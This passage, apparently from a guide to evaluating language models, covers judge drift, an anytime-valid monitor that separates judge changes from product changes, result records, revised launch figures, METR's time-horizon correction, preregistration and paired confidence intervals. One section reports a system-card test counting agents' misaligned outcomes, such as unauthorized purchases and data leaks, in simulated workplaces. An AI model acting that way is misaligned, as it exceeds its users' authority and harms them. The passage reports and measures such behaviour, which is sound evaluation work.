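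When the GPT judges scored a larger pool of 220 proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 in the audit, and they disagreed on 33 percent of decisions. Calibration with the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19 percent. The audit had detected the shift but underestimated it, so a result near a threshold calls for a larger check. About 24 anchors were enough for healthy judges, as long as the anchors included both sound and flawed items. The anchors also have to come from the subject the judge will score, because Mistral behaved so differently on proposals and code.

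### Whether the newer judge is better

This kind of audit measures how much two judges differ, but determining which is better requires a separate comparison with human labels. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports such a comparison on four datasets with human or reference judgments. It covers two series of judges: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

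Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges showed a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Both gains came from moving from Qwen3-1.7B to 4B, which raised accuracy from 46 to 62 percent on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. No MiniMax update brought a reliable improvement on any dataset. No judge was best on all four datasets, so a team has to compare judges on its own kind of material.

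Better judges still had biases, though smaller ones. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Having the judge compare every pair in both orders removes much of this problem but doubles the number of comparisons.

Polling the same judge several times helps less than one might expect, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. If the correlation between errors is ρ, then K votes contain about as much information as

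K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Yang and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on LLMBar. With ρ at 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04 independent ones. Five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy from 46.3 to only 48.2 percent.

Switching to a better judge can also make new results hard to compare with old ones. Among Zhang and Yang's six judges, the new Gemma agreed best with human reviewers on soundness, with a rank correlation of 0.59, while the others ranged from 0.29 to 0.35. Keeping the old Gemma for the sake of comparison over time would mean keeping a clearly worse judge. Switching to another model family would be no less disruptive, since swaps between families changed 40 to 77 percent of the top group.

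### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

A team can audit a replacement judge in advance only if it knows the replacement is coming. When a provider changes a hosted judge without notice, the team sees only that scores have dropped. Li's method, designed for this situation, monitors a product that answers users all day and determines whether a drop in scores comes from the product (the "system") or from the judge.

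The method needs a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors, which the team collects before monitoring starts. In Li's main setup there are 200 anchors, and the current judge rescores one, picked at random, after every five items of live traffic. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors' scores, so if the judge's scores move away from the human labels, the judge has changed.

For each rescored anchor, let y be the judge's score and h the human label, both between 0 and 1. The rescaled gap between judge and human is

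g = (y − h + 1) / 2

so g is 0.5 when they agree and lower when the judge is harsher than the human. The original judge's average gap over all the anchors is the baseline q. It doesn't have to be 0.5, because a judge that has always been slightly lenient has not drifted.

The method then treats evidence as a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the next gap will be below the baseline. Each anchor multiplies the wealth by

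e = 1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. A second series of bets, with the sign reversed, looks for a judge that has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and wealth does not grow on average. If the judge has become harsher, wealth in the first series tends to multiply.

Suppose the baseline q is 0.525 and the new judge scores 0.15 lower on average. With λ kept at 2 for simplicity, three anchors might go like this:

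| Human label h | Judge's score y | Gap g | Multiplier e | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.425 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.30 | 1.48 |

If this pattern repeated, wealth would pass 100 at the 36th anchor, after 180 items of live traffic.

The alarm goes off when the wealth from any series of bets reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of qualities the judge scores and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With five qualities and a risk of 10 percent, the threshold is 100. A series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever turning 1 into 100. There are ten series, two for each quality, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 percent. This holds no matter how often the team looks at the results, so the method is called anytime-valid.

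A similar process watches the live scores for a drop in the product's quality. A harsher judge can set off this alarm too, sometimes before the anchors have revealed the change, so the method waits for a guard window of W items before blaming the product. If T_anchor and T_system are the points at which the two alarms first go off, the verdict is:

- **none** if neither alarm goes off
- **judge** if the anchor alarm goes off and T_anchor ≤ T_system + W, or if it is the only alarm
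- **system** if the product alarm goes off and no anchor alarm follows within W items

In one of Li's simulated runs, the judge became stricter at item 300. The anchor alarm went off at item 735 and the product alarm at item 1,098, so the verdict was "judge".

### How well the method works

Li tested two real changes to the judge. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made the judge slightly more lenient overall, and the other used the stricter prompt described above. Each condition had 60 simulated runs of 1,200 items.

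| | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model, correctly detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, correctly blamed on the judge (W = 300) | 110 of 120 | all |
| False alarms when nothing changed, Li's method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms when nothing changed, repeated z-tests | 75% | 67% |

The last row shows a method that Li describes as standard practice in industry. After every new anchor, it tests whether the recent average gap differs from the baseline at the 5 percent level. One such test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, but 20 independent tests give at least one 64 percent of the time, and a monitor runs far more than 20. On chatbot answers, 16 of 60 runs raised the alarm before the judge had changed.

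The stricter prompt is a harder test of attribution than the change of model. The new model was a more lenient judge, so it couldn't set off an alarm that looks only for falling quality. With the stricter prompt and a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers, compared with 10 when the window was 300.

Too few anchors can make the method misleading. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, a simulated harsher judge was mistaken for a problem with the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product alarm went off long before the anchors had provided enough evidence. With the same small set, the method detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 4 of 60 runs. The full setup costs about 64 percent as much as having the strong judge score every item.

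A "judge" verdict also doesn't rule out that the product has become worse. The product had become worse in half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs too, because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable. The team still has to check the product by scoring old and new outputs with the same judge.

A team that compares candidates once a month can use a simpler version, in which it rescores the whole anchor set before each round and withholds the candidates' scores if the judge's scoring has shifted. If it checks for a shift with an ordinary significance test every month, false alarms will still build up.

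### When the judge is the same but the outputs are new

Anchors are old outputs, so they can't reveal that an unchanged judge has trouble with new ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters to tell right from wrong answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The training answers came from older, weaker models, and the test answers came from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell on the newer models' answers for every judge and training method.

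Part of the fall could be because strong models make subtler mistakes. But judges trained on the stronger models' answers did up to 7.6 points better on the same test, so outdated training was also a cause. The retrained judges were about as accurate on the old answers as the original judges had been, but they could still give different verdicts. Two judges that are each right 80 percent of the time can disagree on as many as 40 percent of pairs.

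Large general-purpose judges may hold up better, but a team still has to check them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked an older judge before using it on five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It compared the judge's labels with its authors' own on 105 responses, chosen before any of the judge's output was available. The judge agreed with the authors on 102 of the 105 when labelling whether a response described the model's reasoning faithfully, but it had labelled every response faithful and so missed all three that were not. A check like this needs plenty of bad outputs, which the team may have to look for or write itself.

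When a judge's agreement with human raters falls, one remedy is to rewrite its prompt using recent human ratings. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) automated this for conversations between shoppers and a chatbot, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Each run had 500 turns, and the mix of good and bad conversations changed abruptly after turn 214. Software rewrote the prompt up to six times per run. The team compared 12 combinations of judge and rewriting method with the fixed original prompt.

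With rewriting, all 12 combinations beat the fixed prompt by the end. Right after the change, though, every one of them lost some of its advantage, and some runs did worse than the fixed prompt. In one type of run, a method that rewrote only the rubric had 58 percent less error than the fixed prompt before the change, 12 percent more right after it, and 25 percent less at the end. Most combinations did not fully regain their earlier advantage, possibly because the rewritten prompts had become too specialized to the earlier conversations. The experiment assumed immediate and reliable human ratings, which few teams have.

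This kind of continuous repair is a problem for model selection because if the prompt changes between two candidates, their scores are no longer comparable, even though the judge has improved. A team can collect human ratings all the time, but should change the prompt only between rounds and then rescore the models it still wants to compare.

### Pinning a judge and replacing it

Pinning a judge means fixing its exact version, rubric and settings, and the code that parses its verdicts. An open model with stored weights is the safest choice for the judge, as it is for the control model in a setup check, because a provider will eventually retire even a dated version of a hosted model.

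A pinned judge also falls behind the models it scores. Human labels can correct for its errors, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, adding its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels required. An old judge saves the least work on the strongest new models, which are usually the ones a team most wants to test.

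More verdicts from the same judge can't replace those labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for a style, such as long answers. If one model writes longer answers and wins more often, its answers may be better, or the judge may favor length. A few trusted labels make it possible to test which is true. Among 15 judges, the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most advanced ones, which is another reason to replace an old judge eventually.

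A team therefore needs two sets of human-labelled items. It uses frozen anchors to check whether the judge has changed, and a fresh sample of outputs from each round's candidates to check whether the judge is still good enough. If the judge's scores on the anchors are stable but it agrees poorly with the human labels on the fresh sample, restoring the old version won't help, and the team needs a better judge.

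*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, shows how to choose a language-model judge. The judge had to meet two standards of agreement with human planners before it could grade any of the benchmark's answers. On one, which corrects for chance agreement, the judge scored 0.54 and the human experts averaged 0.43. *MA-Bench* then froze the judge and repeated every result with a second judge from another provider.

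The best time to replace a judge is while the old one still works, because the old and new judges can then score the same saved outputs. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses one panel of judges for each version of its leaderboard. When a tested model is no longer available, its old score stays on the leaderboard, labeled with the panel version. Readers can then see which panel gave the score, but they still can't compare scores from different panels.

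Rescoring saved outputs with the new judge makes their scores comparable, provided that the rescoring works. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents that comes with a command for regrading old runs. On four older files of airline tasks, regrading changed 77 of 800 results and reversed the order of two models. On four files of telephone-service tasks, the command misread how the agents had been run, and scores dropped by 59 to 82 points without an error message. Before using a new judge, a team can check for such errors by running the old one on the saved files through the same software. If this doesn't reproduce the archived scores, the fault is in the files or the software and would affect the new judge's scores too.

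## Recording and reporting results in a fixed form

After scoring, a team still has to turn the item scores into the number it will publish. It decides how to handle failed runs, how to combine several attempts, how much each task counts and which statistical model to fit. Each choice can change the published number even when the outputs stay the same, so the protocol should also fix the reporting form.

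### Failed runs and the denominator

Suppose candidate A takes a test of 100 items. It gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and the other 10 runs crash. A scores 80.0 percent (80/100) if the team counts crashes as failures and 88.9 percent (80/90) if it drops them. Candidate B gets 84 right with no crashes, so it scores 84.0 percent under either rule. B leads by 4.0 points under the first rule and trails by 4.9 under the second.

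Dropping the items on which a model crashes, instead of scoring them as zero, multiplies its score by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of items dropped. Dropping 10 percent of the items raises A's score by a ninth, and models that crash more often gain more.

The right rule depends on why the runs crashed. If the evaluator's server failed, the team should rerun those items. If A wrote a program that used up all the memory, the crash should count as A's failure. If nobody can tell, A's score on the full test lies between 80 and 90 percent, and the team can't yet say whether A or B is better.

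The effect can be much larger in practice. One task in the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues asks models to rate software vulnerabilities in a standard notation, and the released code dropped every rating it couldn't read, which affected nine of the ten models. When the auditors gave the unreadable ratings the worst possible score instead, the nine models' results fell by a median of 55.9 points and by as much as 85.4. Those are the two most extreme ways to treat unreadable ratings, so these drops are the largest this choice could cause.

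### Attempts, weights and units

Evaluators often run each item several times. Suppose a model makes three attempts at each of five items and succeeds 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 times.

| Rule | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 46.7 |
| Correct at least once (called pass@3) | 80.0 |
| Correct in at least two attempts | 40.0 |
| Correct every time | 20.0 |

All four are legitimate measurements. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can test three solutions and keep the one that works, while the strictest rule suits an agent that works unattended. A score of 80 from one model and a score of 40 from another can't be compared until the reader knows which rule produced each.

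The weights given to tasks can change which model ranks first. Suppose a benchmark has one task with 900 questions and another with 100. Model A scores 80 percent on the first and 50 percent on the second, while model B scores 78 and 60 percent. If every question counts equally, A wins by 77.0 to 76.2. If both tasks count equally, B wins by 69.0 to 65.0.

Two scores can also share a name but have different units. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compares two evaluation scripts that use the same L but count length differently.

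| | Length in tokens | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Computing perplexity per word instead of per token raises it by 13 percent for the first model and 61 percent for the second. The two models split text into tokens differently, so no single conversion factor would make the columns comparable.

Some reporting rules adjust scores for a known bias. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports length-adjusted scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Longer answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's grading criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

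| | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 55.0 |

Luna is 0.2 points behind GPT-5.5 Instant before the adjustment and 1.9 points ahead after it. OpenAI writes that Luna improved on every evaluation, which is true only of the adjusted scores. The adjustment is reasonable, and OpenAI reports both scores and the average answer length, so readers can see how much of the gain depends on the adjustment.

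### A minimum record

Official guidance on keeping records is recent and voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The report advises evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and the judge, to record the model version, provider, settings and exact code version, and to label each run as debugging, development or final.

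The table combines this advice with fields from Batzner and colleagues' format and the audit by Berriche and colleagues.

| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Run ID, date, purpose and who ran it | Was this run meant to count, and did the developer test its own model? |
| Exact model version and provider | Did the same name refer to the same model? |
| Version of the evaluation and its code | Did both scores come from the same software? |
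| Item IDs and a fingerprint of each item's text | Did both models get the same questions? |
| Prompts as sent, sampling settings, limits and tools | Did both models run under the same conditions? |
| Every output, including failed attempts | Can a new scorer mark the old answers? |
| Status of each attempt: completed, refused, unreadable, timed out or crashed | Which results are missing, and why? |
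| Score of each attempt, with the judge's output | Which items account for a change in the total? |
| Number of attempts, planned and made | Did one model get more chances? |
| Metric, unit and direction | Is a higher number better, and per what? |
| Numerator, denominator and task weights | Can a reader recalculate the total? |
| Analysis code and its settings | Would the same item scores give the same result today? |
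| Link to any earlier record it replaces | What did the team publish before? |

The status field needs to be separate from the score, because a crash stored as 0 looks the same as a wrong answer, and nobody can later score crashes by a different rule. If storage or time is short, the outputs and statuses are the most important to keep, because a team can rebuild many of the totals from them.

Every Eval Ever is a shared format for such records, with a public collection that had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models by May 2026. Each run has one file for its summary scores and can have a second file with the individual items. The format requires the source of the result, the evaluation software, the model, the dataset, the score and the meaning of the metric. The settings used to generate answers, the date of the run and errors on individual items are optional.

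The required fields alone can resolve some disagreements between published scores. LLaMA 65B has two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different evaluation harnesses. Batzner and colleagues keep both as valid records and name the harness in each, so a reader can see why the scores shouldn't be compared.

### What a schema cannot guarantee

A file can pass every check and still omit information a reader needs. Batzner and colleagues measured how often contributors filled in each field, averaging over 31 sources and formats. Temperature and the output limit were present in 23 percent of records, the service that ran the model in 27 percent, and the number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate in 30 percent. Batzner and colleagues deliberately accept incomplete records because a stricter format would exclude most existing results.

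The figure for services also depends heavily on the weighting. It is 27 percent when each format counts equally but about 2 percent when each result does, because the largest sources rarely report services.

Automatic checks can verify the form of a record but not the truth of its contents. If somebody enters the wrong temperature, the file will still pass. Conversion software can introduce errors too. When the converter for lm-evaluation-harness finds no numerical score for an item, it writes 0.0 and marks the answer incorrect. The team then includes missing results in the denominator as wrong answers without having decided to.

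Good records can reveal a discrepancy without showing its cause. Batzner and colleagues reran three older open models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the official one. On one benchmark, the official and new runs used the same recipe but had no items in common, because the data software had changed the order of the rows. On another, one model's official outputs were empty and scored zero, while its new outputs contained text and scored slightly higher. They traced these cases by looking at individual items, but some smaller differences remained unexplained.

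No schema can reveal runs that a team never submitted. If a developer runs a test five times and submits only the best result, the record of that result can be complete and accurate even though the other four runs are missing.

### Comparing one system card with the next

OpenAI's August 2026 card covers updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. In it, OpenAI warns that policies, graders, datasets and other details of its tests change over time, so scores from earlier cards should "generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones. Scores for older models in the new tables come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch.

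A reader can therefore compare models within one table but can't build a trend by copying numbers from successive cards or adding up the gains each card reports. One card might show model B beating model A by 3 points, and the next might show C beating B by 2. C is 5 points better than A only if B is the same model in both cards and the change of test affected all three equally.

The same card shows why a record needs an exact model version. OpenAI kept the July versions of Sol and Luna in its coding and work products, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two models at once. OpenAI also ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting that users get, which reflects most everyday use, and its capability tests at the highest, to estimate the most a model can do. A reader therefore shouldn't assume that the reported safety scores and capabilities apply at the same setting.

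OpenAI's notice is honest and useful, but it doesn't show how much the tests changed. Rerunning a single unchanged older model on the new tests would show this.

### Figures that changed after a launch

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, in a blog post that it withdrew and republished that afternoon. Forlini's *Fortune* article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026), compared archived copies of the page. The table gives some of the changes, in percent. Lower is better for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

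| | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | After republication | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, Astra | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Hallucinations, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

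On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, Astra's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6, although Astra's score did not change. Other changes helped Anthropic, with Fable 5.1 rising from 56.6 to 58.1 percent on HealthBench Professional and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5 to 56.4 percent.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent "our best estimate of available model performance". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, also considered last-minute changes normal because the model and test setup are often still changing in the days before a launch.

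Noise from new runs could easily explain small changes, such as a coding score that went from 57.7 to 57.9 percent. It explains the hallucination rates less well, because both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their old values. That looks more like a switch between two versions of the test or analysis. The number of test items would help settle the question, since a fall from 4.2 to 2.0 percent could easily be chance with 200 items but almost certainly not with 5,000. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card doesn't give the number.

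The change on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, came from an incomplete reporting rule. According to a note on the page, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." OpenAI later said that Sol's 11.5 percent came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it was looking into restoring 5.5. A rule that takes the highest score has to list the settings it covers, because otherwise adding a setting can double the score.

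Chen wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a benchmark number. Without such a report, *Fortune* could reconstruct the series of revisions only because the Internet Archive happened to save the page several times that afternoon.

### METR's correction of its time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, corrected its best-known results in March 2026 by changing the analysis alone. It gives models about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting this curve to each model's results:

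p = σ( β(log h − log t) )

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier for test items.

METR should have chosen the h and β that best fit the results. Until March 3, its code also subtracted a penalty of β² from the measure of fit. This regularization made every curve too flat.

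A flat curve exaggerates the horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model succeeds on two thirds of 6-hour tasks. The curve has to pass through that point, so h = 6 × 2^(1/β) hours. With β = 1, the horizon is 12 hours. With β = 0.8, the curve takes longer to fall to 50 percent, so the horizon is 14.3 hours. But the 80 percent horizon, h/4^(1/β), falls from 3 hours to 2.5.

Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, without any new runs. It affected older models less, and the weakest models' horizons tended to rise, so the correction changed the slope of the trend as well as its level. Comparing an earlier model's uncorrected horizon with a newer model's corrected one would understate progress if the earlier model was strong and fairly recent, and overstate it if the earlier model was one of the weakest.

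METR then tested other reasonable analyses, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, its top model at the time, which had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks with public solutions reduced this to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Fitting different curves gave horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5. When METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to allow for failures on easy tasks. These alternatives mostly stayed within METR's very wide confidence intervals, so the choice of analysis matters most to readers who treat the central estimate as exact.

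### Locking the analysis before the results

Since several analyses can be reasonable, a team that chooses among them after seeing the scores can favour a candidate without falsifying anything. Preregistration means writing down the plan, with a date, before collecting the results. A plan for comparing candidates should fix at least:

- the primary metric, including the number of attempts and how to combine them
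- the rules for retries, missing results and exclusions
- the subgroups that the team will report
- the decision rule, such as how large a gain justifies replacing the old model

Subgroup results need a fixed reporting form because nearly always at least one subgroup looks good. If the new and old models are equally good and a benchmark has eight independent categories, the new model will lead in at least one category 99.6 percent of the time, ignoring ties. Exclusions need a rule that doesn't depend on which model benefits. For example, the team can drop an item for every candidate if the item's test environment is broken, and keep it if only one candidate fails.

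*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that also covers the judge's version and prompt, and what to do when the judge refuses to answer. Researchers who use it must disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand and whether early results shaped the plan. Trying fifteen prompts is often legitimate, but readers should know about it.

The date on a plan is convincing only if the team couldn't have already seen the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) meets this condition by committing to a protocol before the models exist. After testing 14 models, the study registered its datasets, 11 configurations, parsing and exclusion rules, and outcome measures on March 25, 2026. It then applied the plan to six models released later. The first, Grok 4.20, provided the confirmatory test, and the study labelled the other five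 results exploratory. A developer can do the same by locking the protocol for the next round before training produces the next candidate.

For safety tests, the plan should also state which results would change the conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, makes this a minimum requirement. A report gets full credit only if it also states whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Otherwise a developer could find a reason to dismiss a worrying score after seeing it.

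Locking a protocol can preserve a mistake in it. If METR had preregistered its old code, the penalty would have been part of the plan. A team that finds such a mistake should publish both the planned result and the corrected one, and explain the difference. It should do the same if it discovers an unexpected kind of crash halfway through. Readers can accept a good reason for departing from a plan if they can see what result the plan would have given.

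### Publishing a correction

Batzner and colleagues propose rules for corrections that would also work for a company's own results page. Contributors never edit a published record. They correct it by adding a new record and linking the two in both directions. If a result was wrong from the start, the old record stays in place with a retraction notice and a short reason, so earlier analyses that used it can still be reproduced.

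A correction notice should give the date, the old and new values, the reason, and every model affected. It should also state whether the team ran the models again or only reanalysed saved results, and give the new comparability version if the scores can no longer be compared with earlier ones. METR's note covers much of this, giving the faulty formula and the date of the fix, and plotting every model's horizon before and after.

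The team has to apply a correction to the whole series. Say an old model got 160 of 200 items right with 8 crashes, and a new one got 166 right with 2. With crashes dropped, they score 83.3 and 83.8 percent. With crashes counted as failures, they score 80.0 and 83.0. If the team adopts the second rule but leaves the old model's published score alone, the chart shows a decline from 83.3 to 83.0, even though the new model scored higher under both rules.

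Readers can check a correction like this themselves if the team publishes a file with one row per attempt, giving the model, item, status and score. A team that must keep its questions secret can list item codes instead of the question text. The file for these two models would need only 400 rows.

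## Deciding from a score difference

A file with one row per attempt lets a team compare two models item by item, which is far more informative than subtracting one total score from the other. The evidence the team needs from this comparison depends on which question will decide the release.

| Question | What the evidence has to show | Effect of a bias that is equal for both models |
|---|---|---|
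| Is the candidate better than the current model? | new − old is above 0 | Cancels |
| Is it no worse? | new − old is above −M | Cancels |
| Is it good enough? | new is at or above a threshold T | Shifts the result by the full bias |

M, the non-inferiority margin, is the largest loss at which the team will still count a model as no worse. The team sets it in advance. The second question needs a margin because no finite test can prove that a loss is exactly zero.

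Suppose a lenient judge gives every model 3 points too many on a safety test. The current model's true score is 93 and the candidate's is 94, so the judge reports 96 and 97. The reported 1-point gain is correct. But if the developer releases only models that score at least 95, the candidate passes with 97 when it should have failed with 94. If the protocol stays fixed, the next candidate's score will also be 3 points too high.

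A frozen protocol is therefore better suited to regression checks, which look for anything the candidate does worse than its predecessor, than to showing that a model is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an example. OpenAI put agents in simulated workplace software and counted the tasks that ended in a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak. It ran the test with and without a policy that tells the agent when to ask for the user's approval. The rates are in percent.

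| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Astra does better than Sol in both columns. But if the limit for release were 10 percent, Sol would pass only with the policy. The policy also helps Sol much more than Astra, which shrinks Astra's lead from 15.4 points to 5.0.

Regression checks can miss a gradual decline when a team always compares against the latest release. With a margin of 2 points and a long enough test, five releases in a row could each lose 1.5 points and pass, for a total loss of 7.5 points. Also comparing every candidate with one fixed older model would expose the decline.

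### A worked example with 500 items

Suppose the old and new models answer the same 500 items under the same protocol.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 380 | 20 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 70 |

In a paired comparison on the same 500 items, the old model scores 80.0 percent and the new one 82.0 percent. The 2.0-point difference comes entirely from the 50 items that only one model got right, 30 for the new model and 20 for the old, since (30 − 20)/500 = 0.02. The models did equally well on the other 450 items, so the difficulty of those items doesn't affect the difference.

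The standard error is roughly how much the difference would vary if the team kept drawing new sets of 500 similar items. With G items that only the new model gets right, L that only the old model gets right, and n items in all, it is

SE = √( [ (G + L)/n − ((G − L)/n)² ] / n ) = √( [0.1 − 0.0004] / 500 ) = 0.014

or about 1.4 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from −0.8 to +4.8.

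A team that had kept only the two totals would have to treat them as if they came from separate sets of items:

SE = √( [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18] / 500 ) = 0.025

That is 2.5 points, and the interval runs from −2.9 to +6.9.

With the paired interval, the candidate passes a non-inferiority margin of 2 points, because the lower end, −0.8, is above −2. The test has not shown that the candidate is better, because the interval includes zero. The candidate would have failed the margin with the wider interval, so it passes only because the item results were saved.

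Pairing helps more when the models tend to get the same items right and wrong. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the same questions. The correlation in this example is 0.68, near the top of that range. If it were 0.3, the standard error would be 2.1 points, the interval would start at −2.1, and the candidate would narrowly fail.

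Five hundred items are too few to reliably resolve a 2-point difference. If the models disagree on about a tenth of items, as here, a candidate that is truly 2 points better has only a 29 percent chance of a significant result. A candidate exactly as good as the old model has the same chance of passing the 2-point margin. Raising either chance to 80 percent takes nearly 2,000 items. Anthropic recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before the run, since it may show that a test is too short to be worth running on a given pair of models.

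### Clustered items and repeated answers

The formula above assumes that the items are independent, but they often come in clusters, such as five questions about one passage or several bugs from one software project. A model that misreads the passage may get all five questions wrong, so they provide less information than five questions on separate passages.

If each cluster has k items, and the differences between the models have a correlation of r within clusters, the standard error grows by a factor of about

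√(1 + (k − 1)r)

If the 500 items are 100 passages with five questions each, and r is 0.4, the factor is 1.6. The standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.3 points and the interval becomes −2.5 to +6.5, so the same 30 gains and 20 losses no longer pass the margin. Anthropic found that on some popular tests the clustered standard error was more than three times the simple one. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as cutting the number of independent items to a ninth.

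Repeating each item has the opposite effect, because averaging several attempts removes some of the noise from random sampling. In the example, the difference between the models has a variance of about 0.10 per item. Suppose 0.06 of that comes from random variation in the answers and 0.04 from items that suit one model better. With five attempts per item, the random part shrinks to 0.012 and the standard error falls from 1.4 points to 1.0. Even unlimited attempts could not bring it below 0.9 points, because the team would still have only 500 items.

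The team has to average the attempts on each item first and then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages. Treating 2,500 attempts as 2,500 independent items would give a standard error of 0.6 points, which is much too small. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, Anthropic suggests scoring each item by the probability the model assigns to the correct letter, which makes repeats unnecessary.

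### A shift that no interval reveals

Now suppose the old model's results came from an archive, and somebody has since improved the answer-extraction rule in a way that adds 2 points to any model's score. The new model, scored with the improved rule, comes out 2 points ahead. The two models are equally good, and the rule change explains the whole difference.

The item results would not reveal this. The interval would still be −0.8 to +4.8, because it describes how the difference varies with the choice of items, and the extraction rule is the same for all the new model's items. A longer test would be more misleading. With 50,000 items and the same proportions, the interval would be +1.7 to +2.3, which excludes the true difference of zero.

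Subtracting the shift gives an interval of −2.8 to +2.8, so the candidate fails the margin it had passed. Rerunning the old model under the new rule would have prevented the error. If the team can't rerun it but knows the shift is at most 1 point in either direction, it can extend the original interval by 1 point at each end. The lower end is then −1.8, still just inside the margin.

The interval also applies to only one configuration, and another prompt template might reverse the verdict. It is valid only if the team didn't choose the candidate for scoring best among many checkpoints on the same test.

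### Gains and losses behind a small average change

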